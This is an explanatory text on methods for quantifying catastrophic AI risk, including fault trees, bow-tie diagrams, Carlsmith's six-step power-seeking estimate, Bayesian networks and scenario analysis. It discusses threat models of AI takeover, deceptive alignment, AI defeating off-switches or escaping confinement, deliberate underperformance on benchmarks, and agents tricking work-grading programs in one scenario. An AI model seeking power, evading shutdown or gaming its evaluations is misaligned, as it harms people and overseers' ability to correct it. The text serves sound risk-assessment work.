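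Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie whose central event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes on the left include deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, and the barriers there include testing for abnormal behaviour. The barriers on the right include internationally coordinated shutdown and human oversight, but oversight seems unlikely to work after people have lost effective control. To count it as a barrier, an analyst would need to move it to the left or choose an earlier central event, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop.

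### Pathways to a superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early fault tree for AI. The top event is a global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by a superintelligent AI. The model covers only one scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, its successors become far more intelligent than humans in every respect (the "takeoff"), and one or more of them gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world.

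The top event occurs only if the AI both gains this advantage and acts unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions, so all six must hold. Barrett and Baum add boxes for interventions, borrowed from the influence diagrams that decision analysts use, and connect them to the events they could affect.

| Condition | How it could come to hold | Interventions drawn on this branch |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Neither physics nor the limits of human ability rule it out | None |
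| People build a seed AI | They design a new kind of AI, copy a human brain into a computer, or find some other way | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | The AI takes off quickly or slowly, and nobody has confined it or it escapes | Review boards, enhanced human abilities, confinement, other AIs that restrain it |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the programming is faulty, or someone interferes | Encouragement of safety research |
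| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Greater intelligence does not make it cooperative | None |
| Nothing deters the AI | It sees no threat to its own interests | None |

Removing any one of the six conditions would prevent the catastrophe, as removing A did in the small tree. But most interventions only weaken a condition, so Barrett and Baum attach them to individual routes lower in the tree. For example, a review board might stop a large project to imitate parts of the brain but overlook an AI that emerges from existing networks. Enhancing human abilities helps only if the takeoff is slow, because by definition nobody could keep up with a fast one. The intervention of encouraging safety research is connected to 30 events, one for each combination of three approaches to safe goals, five kinds of failure and two periods, before and during takeoff.

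The tree has seven routes to a seed AI, six ways for it to take off, and two ways for a superintelligence to end up uncontained afterwards. That makes 84 combinations, without considering the AI's goals.

Gates are also easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate the condition with "and". Only "and" fits their definition of containment, because an AI that takes off but stays confined gains no advantage over anyone. With "or", confining a superintelligence would do nothing to prevent the catastrophe once the takeoff had begun.

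In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave the gate type undecided and label it "AND/OR?". Developers could build several kinds of safety into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to correction, or something else. If any one of these is enough to make the AI safe, the attempt fails only when all of them fail, which is an AND gate. If the AI needs all of them, the attempt fails when any one fails, which is an OR gate. Suppose there are four measures and each independently has an even chance of failing. The attempt then fails about 6 percent of the time with an AND gate and about 94 percent with an OR gate. Finding out which gate is right would matter much more than better estimates of the four probabilities.

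Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in the model because they considered many of its quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The top event requires a superintelligence, so the model also cannot represent the accumulative pathway that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many weaker systems erode society's ability to recover. An analyst would need a separate tree for that pathway.

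### Where AI does not fit the trees

Engineers developed fault trees for machines with separate parts. In a power grid, for example, they can calculate how often the power will go out from how often the generators, lines and transformers fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that a neural network does not divide into separate parts. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the tree, for instance by meeting its objective through a shortcut its designers had not imagined. The paper compares assessing an AI system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

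Their framework traces pathways to harm, as engineers do, but changes how assessors find the pathways and what they estimate. Assessors go through a taxonomy of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the things it can act on, and ask what hazard each could create. They trace causal chains between those aspects and harms to society. They choose bands of likelihood and severity, each of which may cover a factor of ten, rather than exact probabilities, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

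Bands suit a field with so little data, but the uncertainty multiplies with each step in a pathway. If an analyst gave each of five steps its own tenfold band, the highest product would be 100,000 times the lowest. Breaking a pathway into steps therefore helps only if people know more about the steps than about the pathway as a whole.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a step-by-step pathway for each of six risks, without numbers or gates. Each pathway has a hazard, an event and a consequence, much like the middle line of a bow-tie. For biological weapons, which represent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the hazard is an AI tool for designing organisms. A malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen, and many people die. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model that can break into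 computers, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure.

The pathways differ most in where people could interrupt them. Developers can limit the capabilities of a biological design tool, and health services can prepare for a pandemic. In a sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones that wipe out humanity, so Chin puts nearly all the measures before the AI exists, such as halting development when models come close to automating research. In a gradual loss of control, AI systems take over people's jobs until people can no longer support themselves. The hazard there is AI's ability to do many tasks well, and most people want AI to have that ability, so the measures come later and concern how society uses AI and provides for those who lose work.

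The remaining two risks depend less on what models can do. For environmental harm, the hazard is data centres that use a lot of energy, and the measures range from more efficient training to removing carbon from the air. Geopolitical conflict arises when a race to develop AI raises tension until almost any incident could start a war. Most of the remedies are diplomatic, and a safety team at an AI company could do little about this risk.

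Chin acknowledges that each pathway is only one example and that others are plausible. The pathway for sudden loss of control follows a fictional story, so it is particularly weak evidence about which steps matter. The pathways are more useful for checking who is responsible for what. An organisation that tests only the capabilities of new models would miss most of the places where Chin's gradual, environmental and geopolitical pathways could be stopped.

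### A bow-tie with numbers

A June 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, assigns probabilities across a whole bow-tie diagram. The central event is humanity losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats: self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment, AI that resists changes to its values, AI that defeats its off-switch, and deliberate misuse. Each threat has two or three preventive barriers. The right side shows six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, each with its own barriers.

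The preprint multiplies the probability of each threat by the probability that each of its barriers fails. For example, it assigns deceptive alignment a probability of 20 percent. Training the AI to accept correction fails 60 percent of the time, monitoring fails 50 percent of the time, and other alignment techniques fail 45 percent of the time. The product is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45, or 2.7 percent. The preprint adds the products for all six threats to get the probability of the central event. It also assigns each input a range and repeats the calculation 1,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The median result is 12.8 percent, and 90 percent of the results lie between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

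That interval is much narrower than the evidence justifies. The simulation draws each input separately, so high values for some cancel out low values for others. But if the experts who estimated the inputs were too optimistic, the inputs would all be wrong in the same direction. Setting every input on the left to the bottom of its range gives about 4 percent, and setting them all to the top gives about 30 percent.

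The preprint also assumes that barriers fail independently and that the threats hardly overlap. Yet the same alignment techniques protect against three of the threats, and limits on computing power protect against three. The diagram also lists an AI defeating its off-switch as a threat on the left and a global emergency shutdown as a barrier on the right, but whatever defeated the switch might well defeat the shutdown too.

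The preprint's severity score of 1.85 out of 10 includes the probability of losing control as a factor, so it would be low even with poor safeguards. The score therefore doesn't support the preprint's conclusion that safeguards would usually limit the damage once control was lost. Without that factor, the central values add up to about 14 on a scale that ends at 10, because the formula adds six consequences together.

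The inputs are published guesses, or the preprint's inferences from them. For many of the barriers, according to the notes, the figure does not appear in any source. The failure rate for confining an AI, for instance, comes partly from games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The preprint reports that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak support because the inputs came from such estimates. Its calculation is still easier to criticise than a bare forecast of 12.8 percent, since anyone can replace an input and see how the result changes.

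### Branches that nobody drew

Even a tree with correct gates and good probabilities will mislead if it lacks a branch. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested in *Fault Trees* whether people notice a missing branch. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of every hundred failures each branch would explain. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Some people saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism.

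Students who saw the full tree attributed about 39% of failures to those three branches and 8% to "all other problems". If students given the shorter tree had noticed the missing branches, they should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Garage mechanics did better, but they still put only about 22% under "all other problems" instead of about 44%.

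Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a problem more weight when the tree split it into two branches. Barrett and Baum's tree has several branches for newly designed AI and one for copying a whole brain, so readers may judge newly designed AI more likely partly because it has more branches.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people fail to account for missing branches mainly because they don't think of causes that aren't in front of them. Unclear categories make the problem worse, because people can't tell where a cause belongs. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully correct for the missing branches. So asking experts to review a finished tree is only a partial remedy, and they are likely to do worse on AI than the mechanics did on the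 cars they repaired every day.

Barrett and Baum put a catch-all branch at most levels of their tree. This keeps the logic complete, but the car experiment suggests that people will give such a branch too little probability. Wisakanto and colleagues use their taxonomy to prompt assessors to consider hazards they might otherwise miss, and advise leaving a generous margin for hazards nobody can foresee. Analysts can also ask experts to list causes before they see the tree, or have two teams draw trees separately and compare them. Where records exist, an analyst can draw a tree from the older incidents and calculate what share of the later ones fit none of its branches. That share is a better starting estimate for the catch-all branch than an impression of how complete the tree is.

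## Putting probabilities on a chain of events

Analysts need a probability for every event to calculate the results of a fault tree's gates. Engineers can often get these probabilities by counting past failures. For events that have never happened, forecasters instead estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the estimates.

### The chain rule

The formula behind this is the chain rule. For three preconditions and an outcome, it is

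P(A and B and C and outcome) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(outcome given A, B and C)

In the running example, A is that AI systems complete month-long research projects unaided, B that the supply of computing power keeps growing, and C that nobody imposes a binding slowdown. The outcome is that the pace of AI progress doubles by 2030. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

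| Question | Answer | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| Does A hold? | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| If A holds, does B? | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| If A and B hold, does C? | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| If all three hold, does the pace double? | 0.6 | 0.126 |

Each step is at least as likely as not, yet the whole pathway has only about one chance in eight.

This is not the probability that the pace doubles. At least one precondition fails in the other 79 percent of cases, and the pace might double anyway, for example because human researchers with AI assistance do the work. Suppose the chance of that is 0.03. Then

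P(outcome) = 0.21 × 0.6 + 0.79 × 0.03 = 0.126 + 0.0237 ≈ 0.15

A forecaster who gives 0.126 as the probability of the outcome assumes that no other route can produce it. This error is small here only because 0.03 is small. If that figure were 0.15, the total probability would be about 0.24, and almost half of it would come from other routes.

The chain rule is exact and doesn't assume that the steps are independent. It also works in any order, so forecasters can use it to check their estimates. A forecaster who puts A at 0.6 and B given A at 0.7 has put the chance of both at 0.42. If she also puts the overall chance of B at 0.6, her estimates imply a probability of 0.7 for A given B, which she may not believe.

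The hard part is estimating each event's probability on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. If AI systems could do a month of research unaided, for example, governments would have more reason for alarm, so a binding slowdown would be more likely than it looks today. A forecaster who forgot to assume this capability would overestimate the probability that no binding slowdown occurs.

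### A six-step estimate of existential risk

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six conditional forecasts to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith worries that they would tend to seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with most goals.

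His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities, which he published in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The table compares their median probabilities with those of Carlsmith and two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo. Each probability is for a step happening if all the steps above it have happened.

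| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
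| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% |

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit one of the steps, such as a system somebody builds out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only 15 percent of its value is enough to produce that doubling. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also admitted his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

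The reviewers disagreed far more. David Thorstad's overall estimate was 0.00002 percent, largely because he put the probability that safe systems would be difficult to build at 0.1 percent and the probability that humans would permanently lose power at 0.5 percent. Nate Soares's overall estimate was above 77 percent.

Breaking an estimate into steps helps locate the source of such disagreements. Kokotajlo's product is more than a hundred times Garfinkel's, but they differ by no more than a factor of five on any single step. They differ most on how hard safe systems are to build, and next most on whether people could still recover after the damage had started. Those two questions would be good starting points for a discussion between them.

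Carlsmith and the superforecasters also agree more than their overall figures suggest. Multiplying the probabilities of only the first four steps gives about 14 percent for Carlsmith and 10 percent for the superforecasters, so both think it quite possible that AI systems seeking power will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagree more about what would follow, including whether permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe, which the superforecasters doubted. The answer depends partly on how much good AI systems would do with the future. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, says he did not defer to them on this because he considers it substantially a question of ethics. He moved only a little towards their overall figure, since their written arguments had not persuaded him and their forecasting record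 is less proven on such distant questions.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that splitting an outcome into many steps makes the probability estimate too low, almost regardless of the subject. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses three ways it could happen.

People find it hard to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of a later one. For example, to judge whether humanity would permanently lose power, a forecaster has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, developers have probably ignored warnings and governments have probably failed to act, so the next failure is more likely than it would be in a world chosen at random. A forecaster who is still picturing today's world will treat the steps as more independent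 than they are.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If ten steps each have a 99 percent chance, all ten happen about 90 percent of the time. A forecaster who never goes above 90 percent would put the same chain at about 35 percent.

Finally, the conclusion may be true even if one of the steps is false. Carlsmith agrees, and calls his product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking systems. Treating it as the whole risk would be the same mistake as giving 12.6 percent instead of 15 percent in the running example, though nobody knows how large the error would be in his case.

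In reply, Carlsmith points out that people asked a single question about catastrophe can overlook how much would have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Psychologists have also found that people overrate detailed stories, which pushes estimates up. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He concedes that this proves little, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

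Soares objected that survival, not catastrophe, requires many things to go right. This would reverse the bias. If a good future needs six successes and a forecaster gives each an 80 percent chance, the product is 26 percent, which leaves 74 percent for failure. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, but he kept the same steps and treated the failure of any one of them as enough for safety, so his version doesn't test this objection. A better test would be to list the conditions for a good outcome separately, estimate their probabilities, and check whether the total probabilities of a good outcome and of catastrophe add up to 100 percent.

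Some evidence suggests that the bias affects real forecasts. In the comments on the published reviews, Garfinkel wrote that his 0.4 percent estimate surprised him and that he would have expected closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have lowered his answer, even if catastrophe does require them all. Kokotajlo said that his view was more pessimistic than the product of his probabilities, and gave the fallacy as a reason.

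The superforecasters' overall figure is five times the product of their medians, but a discrepancy like this can arise without any forecaster making a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 10 and 100 percent, another gives them 100 and 10 percent, and a third gives both 10 percent. The median for each step is 10 percent, so the medians multiply to 1 percent. But two of the three forecasters put the whole chain at 10 percent, so the median overall estimate is 10 percent. A question's wording can matter as much as the number of steps. The same superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that people could build the kind of power-seeking system Carlsmith describes by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by then. Carlsmith notes that the two definitions differ, though he is not sure they differ enough to explain the gap.

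The objection applies to a forecaster who judges related steps as if they were independent, never gives a step a probability near 100 percent, or treats one pathway as the only one. A forecaster can avoid it by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then adding the probability of the other pathways. A long list of steps is not in itself evidence of bias, but it is reasonable to suspect bias when the product of a forecaster's step probabilities is far from the estimate she would have given before seeing the list.

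### Networks for shared causes and several routes

A chain can also mislead because it leaves out why its steps tend to occur together. A Bayesian network shows those reasons in a diagram without loops. Every node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. To find the probability of one complete set of states, the analyst multiplies the matching entries, one from each table.

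Suppose that heavy investment in AI makes both A and B more likely. In the chain, this common cause was hidden inside the probability of B given A, but a network can give it a node of its own. These numbers are invented too:

| Node | Fed by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stays high | Nothing | 0.5 |
| A: month-long projects unaided | Investment | 0.8 if high, 0.4 if not |
| B: computing power keeps growing | Investment | 0.9 if high, 0.3 if not |
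| C: no binding slowdown | A | 0.5 if A holds, 0.8 if not |
| The pace doubles | A, B and C | 0.6 if all three hold, 0.03 otherwise |

The tables reproduce the numbers in the chain. For example, the probability that A and B both hold is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

where the first term covers high investment and the second covers low investment. B has a probability of 0.6 overall, so a forecaster who treated A and B as independent would get 0.36, which is too low. C has a probability of 0.62 overall, and using that figure instead of 0.5 would make the answer too high. Treating all three as independent gives 0.22, close to the correct 0.21, because the two errors nearly cancel. Ignoring the links between steps can therefore bias an estimate in either direction, whereas the multiple-stage objection usually assumes that it makes the estimate too low.

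Evidence about one node also changes the probabilities of others. If A turns out to be false, the probability of B falls from 0.6 to 0.45. A doesn't cause B in this network, but A's failure suggests that investment has dried up, which would make B less likely.

The same network can represent several routes to the outcome. In the last table, the probability of 0.03 applies to seven combinations, including the one in which B and C hold but A does not. In that case, human researchers with AI assistance could still double the pace, so an analyst who takes this route seriously might give the outcome a probability of 0.3 instead. This combination occurs 14 percent of the time, so the change raises the outcome's total probability from 0.15 to about 0.19.

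Large tables are difficult to fill in. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Analysts often use a shortcut called a noisy OR, which asks only how likely each cause is to produce the effect by itself. The effect fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ...

with one bracket for each cause that is present. Ten causes then need only ten numbers. Analysts can add one more bracket, the "leak", for causes that nobody put in the diagram. It does the same job as the catch-all branch of a fault tree.

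A Bayesian network can't contain loops because multiplying the conditional probabilities would no longer give valid probabilities. Suppose fast progress attracts investment and investment speeds up progress. Each has a 0.9 chance if the other is present and a 0.1 chance if the other is absent. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.81 for both, 0.81 for neither, and 0.01 for each of the two mixed cases. These add up to 1.64 instead of the required 1. Without a loop, the analyst can start with the nodes that have no incoming arrows and work forward, and the total is always 1. Giving each node a date removes the loop, as in the chain from the 2027 models to the 2028 models.

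The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to map most of the debate about catastrophic AI risk so that probabilities could be attached to its parts. Its 2022 report extended an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The report covered the routes to human-level AI, how quickly such systems might improve, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control. It mainly provided a map of the arguments, not a forecast. In August 2023, two members of the team and a developer of the modelling software published a much smaller interactive model based on Carlsmith's six steps. Its small size made it far easier for readers to enter their own probabilities.

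### From a scenario to a yearly figure

SaferAI, the organisation behind the risk-modelling paper by Touzet and colleagues, has worked on narrower questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how to estimate the harm one type of misuse would cause in a year, with and without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to nine types of cyberattack.

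Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20 percent, the attempts per group by 60 percent, the chance of success by 50 percent and the damage per success by 20 percent, the total rises to about $35 million. Several moderate effects can together more than triple the expected damage, and a test of a model's skill at one task would not reveal this.

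Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. The kinds of attacker, target and attack in their examples can be combined in 560 ways, so they keep those that are plausible, representative of past attacks, or likely to change most with AI. They then split each attack into stages, working back from the harm as in a fault tree. Small stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But Murray and colleagues warn that a written list of stages may omit routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for. Experts may also imagine different versions of a stage, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not occur. The team therefore leaves a stage whole when splitting it would add more error than it removed.

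Next the team uses past incidents and statistics to estimate the damage without AI, and has a specialist review the numbers. In one test, they sent a reviewer 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This suggests he read carefully, but the test involved only one reviewer and deliberate errors.

The effect of AI is harder to estimate because there are few records of attacks that used it. The team links each quantity to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, and orders the tasks by difficulty. It then asks experts to estimate the quantity for an attacker whose AI system can reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Repeating the question for about five tasks gives a curve relating benchmark score to risk. When a new model appears, analysts can use its score instead of asking the experts again,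 at least until models solve every task and their scores no longer differ.

The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. For each quantity they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

The team combines these ranges with Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. The June 2026 bow-tie preprint drew every input separately, but SaferAI's method takes all the values in one draw from the same expert. If that expert is optimistic about everything, the calculated damage is low, so the final range preserves the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. This method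 would still miss an error that all the experts shared.

A Bayesian network links the stages of each scenario. It shows whether an attacker needs every stage or can choose among alternatives, and it can give several stages a common cause, such as the attacker's skill. Murray and colleagues set the leak, which accounts for paths missing from the network, to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not included every path. They also ignore that more people would presumably try an attack that was more likely to work. Both choices tend to make the estimates too low. The method is also unsuited to harms that build up across society, such as job losses, so it would not cover Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway.

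### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated more damage with the best AI systems at the time of the 2025 experiments than without AI. Their estimates rise much further for a system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks they used. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. No single one of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase, so a company that tracked only the chance of success would miss part of the risk.

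Most of these comparisons rest on estimates by language models rather than people. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. To extend the work to other scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert then looked for implausible values.

The language model's estimates of the chance that a stage succeeds were close to the human experts' estimates. For the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage, it often predicted a much smaller effect of AI than the experts did, and the difference in total risk grew for more capable systems. The experts also disagreed with one another most about these quantities, which, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1. The model was less uncertain than the experts, but nobody can yet check its estimates, so its lower uncertainty doesn't show that it forecasts better.

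Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at present, and publish them so that other specialists can say which number is wrong. Some of the predictions may also be testable. One model predicts that once AI systems master a particular benchmark, a certain kind of attack will become so much more frequent that security firms would notice. The model is probably wrong somewhere if this increase does not appear, but the cause of an increase would be harder to establish because AI systems and the attacks change at the same time.

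### Which link matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows which of the inputs has the most influence on the answer. In its simplest form, the analyst changes one number at a time across its plausible range and leaves the others alone. For the running example, with a total of 0.15 to start from and invented ranges, this gives:

| Input | Range | Probability that the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
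| B given A | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| C given A and B | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Outcome if all three hold | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Outcome if they do not all hold | 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.28 |

Among the preconditions, C matters most because it is the most uncertain. The formula multiplies A, B and C together, so raising any one of them by a tenth has the same effect on the total. They differ in importance only because some have wider ranges than others. An analyst who could learn more about just one precondition should study whether governments will impose a slowdown, and could calculate the value of that information before starting.

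The probability of the outcome by other routes matters slightly more than C, although it is not a link in the chain. It applies to 79 percent of cases, so even a small change in it moves the total. Forecasters may therefore do better to work on this estimate than to keep refining the links.

Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when several inputs move together. Monte Carlo sampling changes all the inputs at once, and the analyst can then see which were high in the draws with the highest totals. Murray and colleagues suggest using their models this way to find which uncertainty most raises the top of the estimated range. They also suggest looking for the disagreement between experts that most affects the result, and expect to find it among the quantities with no upper limit.

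All the cyber models assume that benchmarks accurately measure what AI systems can do. If testers do not try hard enough to bring out a system's abilities, or a system deliberately underperforms, every estimate will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added this shared source of error to the networks, its probability would matter more than any other number in them.

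## From combinations of conditions to whole scenarios

A chain of conditional probabilities runs one way, from early conditions to an outcome, but many of the factors that shape AI's future affect one another in loops. Fast growth in AI capabilities may cause more accidents and attacks. Frequent incidents may lead governments to replace voluntary rules with binding ones, which may then slow that growth. A chain has to start at one of these factors and stop at another, so it always leaves out one of the effects.

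The loop from growth to incidents to rules is a balancing feedback loop, in which a change sets off effects that work against it. In a reinforcing loop, the effects add to the original change, as when better models do better research, which leads to still better models. To tell which kind a loop is, the analyst counts the links where more of the cause means less of the effect. An odd number makes the loop balancing, and an even number (or none) makes it reinforcing. The loop through incidents and rules has one such link, because more rules mean less growth.

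One factor can belong to both kinds of loop. For example, fast growth also attracts investment, which speeds growth up further. Whether growth then accelerates or levels off depends on which loop is stronger and which acts sooner. Arrows alone don't show a loop's strength or timing.

Bayesian networks cannot contain loops. Analysts can get around this by giving each node a date, but the number of possible histories then grows very quickly. Three factors with two states each have eight combinations in any one year and 32,768 possible histories over five years. Analysts therefore often work out which states can occur together before asking what chain of events could lead to them.

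### Striking out impossible combinations

Morphological analysis is the simplest way to do this. The analyst lists the factors and the possible states of each, then removes every combination that contains two incompatible states. Suppose the analyst decides that slow growth and frequent incidents cannot occur together. Two of the eight combinations contain that pair, one with binding rules and one with voluntary rules, so six remain.

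Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI on a large scale. Their framework has 14 factors. Six describe the technology, such as how general it is, how widely it spreads and how abruptly it improves. Three describe its surroundings, including the race to develop it, and five describe control, from technical safety to international governance. Each factor has a few possible states, 47 in all, which the study multiplies out to 15,116,544 combinations. (The multiplication includes only 46 of the states. With all 47, the total would be about 20 million.)

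Nobody could read that many scenarios, but a team can check the roughly 1,000 pairs of states from different factors one by one. Checking pairs misses cases where three states conflict even though no two of them do. For example, a government might be able to afford any two of three projects but not all three.

Kilian and colleagues also surveyed experts, who rated how likely each state was and how much impact it would have. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each pair of states. An average of two likelihoods is not the likelihood that both states occur. If experts gave a sudden jump in capability and a worldwide halt to AI development a 50 percent chance each, the average would be 50 percent, although the two would hardly ever occur together. The consistency check removes such a pair only if somebody judges it impossible.

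The experts surveyed were more uncertain about a future with one powerful AI agent, and confident in a future with many agents interacting. They were also more concerned about alignment failures, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and about systems that seek influence. The survey recorded their opinions of separate conditions. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, the call for participants, explained that the survey did not attempt to add to existing forecasts and that several of its elements were highly speculative.

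A consistency check can use a graded scale instead of a yes-or-no test. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which models possible futures of Earth's technology, scored each pair of conditions from 0 to 3 and kept those that scored 2 or 3. The language model Claude supplied arguments about each pair, but people made the decisions.

None of this gives the order of events. Kilian and colleagues treat the states as nodes in a network and the pairs as links, but a link shows only that two states go together. To get a chain of events, somebody has to decide which state comes first and how it leads to the next.

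### From a grid to a dated story

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published its method for this step. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept nine, chosen to be as causally independent of one another as possible. The nine include whether AI systems can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, whether the United States and China are in an escalating race, and whether at least 20 countries and regions have agreed to restrict the most advanced models.

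Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations, and ruling out one pairing of values for two factors removes 128 of them. The Centre ruled out an escalating US-China race combined with AI that cannot automate AI research, because it judged that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. This judgement removes a quarter of the combinations, and it is debatable. Governments might start racing because they expect automated research, well before anybody achieves it.

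The Centre dropped other combinations because they were less useful to policymakers. It left out futures where powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and said this was not because such futures were unlikely. Readers therefore can't treat a future's absence from the final set as evidence that it is unlikely. They also can't compare the likelihood of the remaining futures, because the Centre decided not to assign probabilities.

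The researchers grouped the surviving combinations into about 10 types, wrote a year-by-year story for each, and revised the stories with 20 experts. The experts' comments changed some of the links. The first drafts assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the published arms race scenario includes both endings.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five scenarios that came out of this process. In one of them, The Plateau, developers run out of high-quality training data, AI agents learn to trick the programs that mark their work, and investors lose interest. In early 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI starts one last training run, with five times more computing power than any public model has used. The story then splits in two, depending on the result of the run.

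If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, but cheap and modest AI tools keep spreading through daily life. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download. In December 2027 a research group removes the model's safeguards, and hackers use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

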